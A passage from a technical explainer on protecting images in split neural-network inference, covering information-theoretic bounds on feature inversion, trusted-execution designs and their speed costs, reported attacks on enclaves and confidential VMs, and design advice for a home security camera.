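Suppose the features narrow a pixel down to a range of 20 equally likely brightness levels. The entropy is log 20, and the bound is 400 ÷ 17.1, or 23.4. Always guessing the middle of the range gives the true minimum of 400 ÷ 12, or 33.3, so the bound is below the minimum, as it should be, and fairly close to it.

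For features without noise, the bound is usually zero. Suppose the features reveal only that two pixels add up to exactly 40. The attacker is still very unsure of each pixel, but the possible pairs lie on a line. A line has no area, so the logarithm of the area is minus infinity and the bound is exp(−∞) = 0. One exact equation is enough to cause this, and an ordinary network produces thousands, because every positive output after ReLU gives an exact equation for the pixels. The bound is still true, but it gives no useful guarantee. Adding a little random noise to the features widens the line into a band, which has an area, so the bound rises above zero.

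Xia and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the features and train the front part to make it count. With ẑ for the features before the noise, they show that

H(x | z) = H(x) − I(z; ẑ)

H(x), the entropy of images in general, does not depend on the network, so training has to lower I(z; ẑ), the information that gets through the noise. To estimate this information, the method groups the features into three clusters per class and treats each cluster as a Gaussian. If a single feature has variance s² within a cluster and the noise has variance σ², the main term of the estimate is ½ · log((s² + σ²) ÷ σ²). With s² = 0.03 and σ² = 0.01, this is 0.69. If training tightens the cluster to s² = 0.01, it falls to 0.35. The features of different dogs move closer together until the noise hides the differences between them, while the features of dogs and ships stay far enough apart for the classifier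 to distinguish them.

They added this term to seven existing defences, including PATROL and dropout, and attacked each with white-box inversion networks. Most of the defended models were VGG-11s split after the second convolution. The table shows averages across the seven defences, with and without the term.

| Images | Classifier accuracy | Increase in squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% → 88.9% | 12.9% | 0.673 → 0.639 |
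| CIFAR-100 | 65.8% → 65.8% | 44.8% | 0.814 → 0.755 |
| TinyImageNet | 51.7% → 51.6% | 17.7% | 0.567 → 0.523 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 81.3% → 81.4% | 40.1% | 0.794 → 0.752 |

The gain comes with no loss of accuracy beyond that from the original defences, which was about three points on CIFAR-10 and five on FaceScrub. But the gain is small, since a 40% higher squared error lowers the PSNR by only 1.5 decibels. After the addition, the reconstructed faces still had an average SSIM of 0.752. Even the best combination left it at 0.669, more than twice the 0.3 threshold below which Zecheng He and colleagues had counted a picture as unrecognisable.

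The training also does not certify a minimum error that holds against every attacker. Nobody can compute H(x) for photographs, so Xia and colleagues replaced it with a constant of their choice. Their estimate also depends on how well a mixture of Gaussians describes the features. It can still be used to rank two networks, and in their experiments the attackers' error rose with it.

### When the attacker knows what images look like

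Fisher information can also provide a guarantee, and this guarantee is easier to compute. The older Fisher information limit applied only to unbiased attacks. Maeng, Guo and colleagues extended it to any attacker in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023).

Their method requires Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the features and a front part without kinks, so designers have to replace ReLU with a smooth function and max pooling with averaging. The leakage for an image is then

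F = 1 ÷ (σ² · d) · sum over all features i and pixel values j of (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

where ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ is the change in feature i for a small change in pixel value j. For unbiased attackers, the average squared error is at least 1 ÷ F. For all attackers, it is at least

1 ÷ (average of F + P)

P represents what the attacker knows beforehand. It is large when the possible images are close together and zero when the attacker knows nothing about them.

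Suppose a feature equals twice a pixel's brightness plus noise with a standard deviation of 20. F is then 4 ÷ 400 = 0.01, so an unbiased attacker's squared error is at least 100. But if the brightness follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, an attacker who ignores the feature and always guesses the average has a squared error of only 25. For this Gaussian, P is 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04, so the new bound is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 20, which no attacker can beat.

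The bound holds even if the attacker knows the front part completely and uses any prior knowledge and any amount of computation, as long as the random noise stays secret. It applies to an average over many images, not to each image, because an attacker who always returned one particular photograph would be exactly right whenever somebody submitted it. Maeng and colleagues point out that F differs between images, so some people's photographs are more exposed than average.

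The bound also covers only a single transmission. If a camera sends ten frames of a still scene with new noise on each, F is ten times as large, and the minimum error in the example would drop from 20 to about 7.

The bound is less reliable for real photographs, because P has no known formula for them. Maeng and colleagues estimate P from sample images by learning in which direction a small change makes an image more plausible, much as diffusion models do. If the estimate misses regularities that an attacker's model has learned, P will be too small and the calculated minimum error too high. They acknowledge this and advise treating the bound as a guideline wherever they estimated P.

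Averaging the leakage over all pixels can also make the guarantee weaker than it needs to be. Suppose the features reveal one property of the image almost perfectly, with a Fisher information of 100, and another hardly at all, with 0.01. The average is about 50, which guarantees only that an unbiased attacker's error is at least 0.02. Calculating the minimum error for each property separately gives 0.01 and 100, which average about 50. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) gives a bound of this second type, adding up the reciprocals of the Fisher information in separate directions.

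### Recognisable faces at a large pixel error

Both guarantees concern squared pixel error, but a picture can have a large pixel error and still be clear. The best defence that Xia and colleagues tested on faces limited their inversion network to a PSNR of 16.8 decibels. Brightening every pixel of a portrait by 37 levels gives the same PSNR, and anybody who knew the person would still recognise the face.

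Real attacks can also rank differently on PSNR than on whether their pictures show the right class. On unprotected ConvNeXt features, Perera and colleagues compared a simple inversion method called DO with FeatInv, which uses the features to steer a pretrained diffusion model. DO had the higher PSNR, 20.9 decibels against 15.2, but CLIP put only 24.1% of its pictures in the same class as the original, compared with 72.4% of FeatInv's. A guarantee that every attacker's PSNR stays below 16 decibels would have ruled out DO's pictures and allowed FeatInv's.

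An attacker can infer an attribute from the features without reconstructing the image, even when a bound on pixel error holds. Whether a face is a man's or a woman's, for example, is one bit, and knowing it barely improves a guess at 150,528 pixel values. With DISCO in place, an attacker could still identify the gender correctly for 61.2% of the faces sent to a smile detector, down from 72.9%. Maeng and colleagues state that preventing accurate reconstruction need not prevent this kind of inference.

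*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility* also contains a theorem that starts to close this gap. Instead of bounding the attacker's error in the image x, it gives a minimum for the error in Ψ(x), a function of the image that the defender chooses in advance. In principle, Ψ could be the list of numbers that a face-recognition network computes to tell people apart, and the theorem would limit how close any attacker could come to the right person's numbers. The function has to be smooth, which excludes a plain yes-or-no attribute, and the features again need noise. A limit for faces also would not cover other identifying details in the image, such as a name badge.

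## What a trusted environment can hold today, 2020 to 2026

Obfuscation tries to make features safe to expose, but if the trusted environment can hold the whole network, no readable features have to leave it. Holding the whole network was impractical in 2018 because SGX enclaves shared 128 MB of memory and could not use a GPU, so YerbaBuena split its networks after the first layers. New servers have neither limit, but phones, cameras and older servers still have similar ones.

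### Two enclaves in a chain

If one enclave is too small for a network, a designer can split the network across two. In *Serdab*, Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020) consider a homeowner who rents servers to analyse video from cameras that watch for intruders and package thieves. An enclave on the first server decrypts each frame, runs the first part of the network and encrypts the resulting features. An enclave on the second server decrypts them and runs the rest. The features cross untrusted hardware only in encrypted form, so the designer can split the network after any layer, based on speed alone.

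The gain in speed comes mainly from processing a stream of frames. While the second enclave works on one frame, the first can already start on the next. If the two enclaves need t₁ and t₂ seconds per frame, a long recording of n frames takes about

n · max(t₁, t₂)

instead of n · (t₁ + t₂). A network that takes four seconds in one enclave would therefore deliver a result every two seconds if the work were split evenly.

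Elgamal and Nahrstedt tested this with five image classifiers on 10,800 frames of surveillance video, using two desktop computers connected at 30 megabits per second. Running a classifier on one frame took between 1.1 seconds for SqueezeNet, the smallest network, and 7.2 seconds for ResNet. Sending the features took 0.01 to 0.12 seconds, and encryption and decryption took less than 2.5 milliseconds. Two enclaves processed the video 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as one.

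The speedup can be more than twofold because each half of a network needs less memory than the whole. AlexNet, for example, needs 243 MB, far more than the 128 MB of a single enclave. Even so, ResNet probably needed around three seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video.

Serdab can also pass the last layers to an ordinary GPU, which raises the speedup to between 3.2 and 4.7. This exposes features again, so Elgamal and Nahrstedt allow it only after each feature map has shrunk below 20 by 20 pixels. They based the limit on a study in which ten people tried to name the object in pictures made from features. Everyone succeeded above 110 by 110 pixels, and accuracy fell sharply between 18 by 18 and 12 by 12 pixels.

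Like YerbaBuena's test, the study measures only visible likeness. The third stage of ResNet-50 would pass such a test because its output maps are only 14 by 14. But it outputs 1,024 of them, and Ren and colleagues used that stage's output to reconstruct pictures that a classifier labelled correctly 70% of the time. Elgamal and Nahrstedt rely on secret weights to prevent such attacks, although they downloaded their own test networks from a public library. The version with two enclaves and no GPU avoids the problem.

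### Protecting the image or protecting the model

Many designs that put part of a network in a trusted environment are meant to protect the model rather than the image. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 papers on such designs. Most concern cloud servers, where the usual aim is to hide the user's input from the operator. Others concern phones and similar devices, where a company wants to hide its model from the device's owner. The weights are valuable and can also reveal something about the training data.

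The two aims call for different layers because early features reveal the most about the input, while the last layers reveal the most about which images the network was trained on. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) tested networks including the three that YerbaBuena's designers had used, but put the last layer in the trusted environment instead of the first ones.

DarkneTZ defends against membership inference, an attack that infers whether a particular image was in the training set. The ordinary operating system runs the first layers and passes the features to TrustZone, the trusted environment on Arm processors. TrustZone runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. In tests on smaller networks, running only the output layer in TrustZone made the attack no more accurate than guessing and added about 3% to processor time.

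Mo and colleagues used a development board comparable to a phone, with 16 MiB of protected memory. Filling this memory with as many layers as possible made a single inference up to ten times slower. Most of the extra time went to starting the protected program, so further images in the same session avoided that delay.

DarkneTZ keeps the photograph and the early features in ordinary memory, so anyone who controls the operating system can copy the picture without reconstructing anything. This is harmless if the attacker is the device's owner, who already has the picture, and Li and colleagues give this reason for not protecting inputs on devices. But Mo and colleagues also count malicious apps and a compromised operating system among their attackers, and DarkneTZ does not protect the photograph from those. TrustZone can take control of a camera's connection, so the picture could go straight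 into protected memory, but the first layers would then have to run there too.

Hiding a few layers may not protect the model very well either. Li and colleagues attacked five representative designs, assuming that the attacker could download published networks and datasets. The attacker's copies of the model were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as a copy made when the whole model was shielded, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was shielded. Owners often make private models by fine-tuning a published one, which can spread private information through all the layers.

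Li and colleagues' own design leaves the published network unchanged outside the enclave and trains small private additions that stay inside. It suits owners who want to protect their model. For owners who also want to protect the user's image, it is much simpler to run everything inside the enclave, if the hardware allows it.

### Larger enclaves, protected virtual machines and GPUs

Before the third generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors, an SGX enclave could use at most 256 MB of protected memory. According to Intel, third-generation processors support up to 512 GB each, or 1 TB in a server with two. VGG-16's 528 MB of weights would take up about 0.1% of one processor's 512 GB.

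Intel made SGX's protected memory larger by changing how it is secured. The older version used a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of checks anchored inside the processor, to detect when someone had replaced current data with an old copy, but the tree limited the memory's size. The newer version uses AES-XTS encryption, which scales to large memories but does not detect old copies. Attackers later exploited this gap.

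Confidential virtual machines are the other large change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, from the server's own software. Developers can run ordinary programs in them without rewriting the code, but the user has to trust everything in the virtual machine, which is far more code than a small enclave contains. Intel announced in October 2026 that it will drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s.

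Nvidia's H100 and B200 extend this protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its connection to the virtual machine, and releases the keys for that connection only after attestation succeeds. Features can still travel between the processor and the GPU, but the server's operator sees only encrypted data. The network was originally split because an enclave could not use a GPU safely, and this protection removes that reason.

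### The cost in speed

The recent measurements are for language models, not image classifiers. They are still a reasonable guide because both kinds of model mostly do multiplications and additions, but image networks transfer data in different patterns.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models entirely inside SGX and TDX, and also tested an H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a confidential H100 server from Google's cloud. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, served several models in turn on one H100, loading and removing them as requests came in. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested B200s.

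| Hardware and use | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 5–6% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| TDX, one processor | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| TDX, two processors | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 in a rented server | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, swapping models | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
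| B200, tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report larger figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. The figures for swapping models are converted in the same way. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* reports that AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, slowed an in-memory database by less than 3%.

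The range for GPUs is wide because confidential mode slows communication with the GPU but hardly slows its arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one operation takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. For an image classifier that needs 50 operations, this adds about 0.6 milliseconds per batch of images. Programmers can avoid most of the delay by recording the whole sequence once and submitting it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Swapping models is slow because the weights have to be encrypted and decrypted each time they move to the GPU.

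A server may not need a GPU. A language model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, the unit of text it generates. VGG-16 needs 15.5 billion per image, about as many as the language model needs for two tokens. The processors in Chrapek and colleagues' tests produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, helped by a built-in matrix unit that programs inside SGX or TDX can also use. An image classifier should therefore take a fraction of a second in a current enclave. Elgamal and Nahrstedt's enclaves took several seconds for some networks and could not use fast mathematical libraries.

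### Running the whole network inside

When the whole network runs inside the trusted environment, a reconstruction attack has no features to work from, even if the weights are public. The operator can still send photographs to the service as an ordinary customer, but learning how the network responds to them doesn't help without another user's features. The protected program can also encrypt the answer, so that the operator sees only when requests arrive, how large they are and how long they take.

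Meta has deployed Private Processing for WhatsApp, which uses trusted execution environments on Meta's servers to process messages for optional AI functions, such as summaries, without giving Meta access to the messages. The deployment shows that a large company considers protected cloud inference practical, although the service mainly processes text.

The security of a trusted environment also depends on attestation. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that attackers could exploit the attestation protocol used by such services. The user's software checks a genuine server but then encrypts its data for a compromised one, so the genuine server's encrypted memory doesn't protect the data. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the check to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may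 have fundamental flaw* (2026). The article names Private Processing among the affected systems.

Many devices cannot run a whole network in a trusted environment. On the board that Mo and colleagues used, TrustZone left 14 MiB for the protected program. At four bytes per number, the output of VGG-16's first convolution takes up nearly all of that, and the second convolution's output is the same size. A program could process the picture in strips, but it would also have to load the weights in pieces. Smaller networks and eight-bit numbers would need less memory.

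Price is another obstacle. Ordinary graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 have no confidential mode. Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, more than 15 times that of an RTX 4090. They estimate that running a whole model in a trusted environment without a protected GPU can make it up to 50 times slower. The estimate comes from older hardware, so it applies more to existing phones and small servers than to current Xeons.

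### Attacks on the trusted environments themselves

All these designs assume that the hardware's security guarantees hold. From October 2025 to November 2026, researchers published several attacks that broke those guarantees on current servers.

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access, because the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers used it to extract keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, as well as attestation keys. With a stolen attestation key, an operator can run a customer's program without any protection while the customer's check still succeeds. The attack also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs, even though it does not touch the GPU.

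De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a memory device from $159 worth of parts that silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. AES-XTS cannot detect this, whereas the older Merkle tree was designed to. On TDX in its default mode, they could read another virtual machine's memory. Even in a stricter mode, they could make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a single visit of a few minutes to install the device. Data centre staff could have both, and someone could also install it while the server is in transit.

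Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious host access to memory protected by SEV-SNP, as Tom's Hardware reported. Two more attacks on SEV-SNP followed in November. Mior can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, but the attacker must control the server's startup firmware and its hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor, and it recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both as laboratory demonstrations. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, but on only one processor model.

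The vendors responded differently to physical and software attacks. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall, dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the complete firmware updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers remain exposed until the server maker releases the update and the operator installs it.

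The refusal to cover physical attacks leaves an important gap because a cloud company has physical access to its own machines. A patched server can still protect customers from network intruders, other customers and administrators without physical access. Protection against the company as a whole also depends on physical security, staff controls and the company's honesty.

Splitting the network inside the server doesn't reduce this risk. In YerbaBuena and Origami, the enclave decrypts the photograph before it runs the first layer, so anyone who can read the enclave's memory gets the photograph itself. Only a design that runs the first layers on the user's device keeps the original image out of a compromised enclave.

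### Choosing a design for a camera

Suppose a homeowner's camera sends one frame per second to a rented server, which uses VGG-16 to classify what is in the driveway. The homeowner trusts the camera but not the server's operator. The connection carries 30 megabits per second, as in Elgamal and Nahrstedt's tests. In the table, the early cut comes after the second pooling layer, as in Origami, and the late cut comes after the fifth. Each number in the features takes four bytes, and an average photograph is a 45-kilobyte JPEG.

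| Design | Multiplications done by the camera | Data sent per frame | Sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut early | 30% | 1.6 MB | 0.43 s |
| Cut early and alter the features | 30%, plus the alteration | up to 1.6 MB | up to 0.43 s |
| Cut late | 99% | 100 kB | 0.03 s |
| Enclose everything on the server | none | 45 kB | 0.01 s |

The early cut protects images only from a casual viewer. An operator who runs a reconstruction attack could probably recover faces and much of the background. This design also sends about 36 times as much data as the JPEG. It may be worth using to reduce the server's work, but not to protect privacy.

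Altering the features makes reconstruction harder but may lower accuracy by a few percentage points. It is worth considering if the camera can hold only the first layers and the server has no trusted environment, provided the homeowner tests it against an attack trained on the altered features.

Cutting the network after its last convolutional layer hides more detail than an earlier cut, but attackers have recovered main objects, colours and layout from comparably deep layers. In VGG-16, this cut would put about 59 MB of convolution weights on the camera and 494 MB of fully connected weights on the server, which makes sense if the camera lacks memory. In ResNet-50, it would leave only one layer of about 8 MB for the server, so the camera could easily run that layer too and send only the result.

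Running the whole neural network inside the trusted environment puts the least load on the camera. The camera checks the server's attestation, encrypts the JPEG and sends it to a confidential virtual machine. The server needs suitable hardware and loses anywhere from a few percent to about a third of its speed, depending on the setup. The operator's ordinary software cannot read the picture or the features, even if the neural network is public. The remaining risks are an unpatched server, a redirected connection and somebody with access to the machine's memory modules.

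For this homeowner, the best choice is a small classifier that runs entirely on the camera, if it is accurate enough. If the task needs a larger network, the whole network should run in a protected environment on a patched server. If neither is possible, the fallback is to split the network early and alter the features. The homeowner should then set the same rules for the stored features as for the video on who may read them, for what purpose, and when the operator must delete them.
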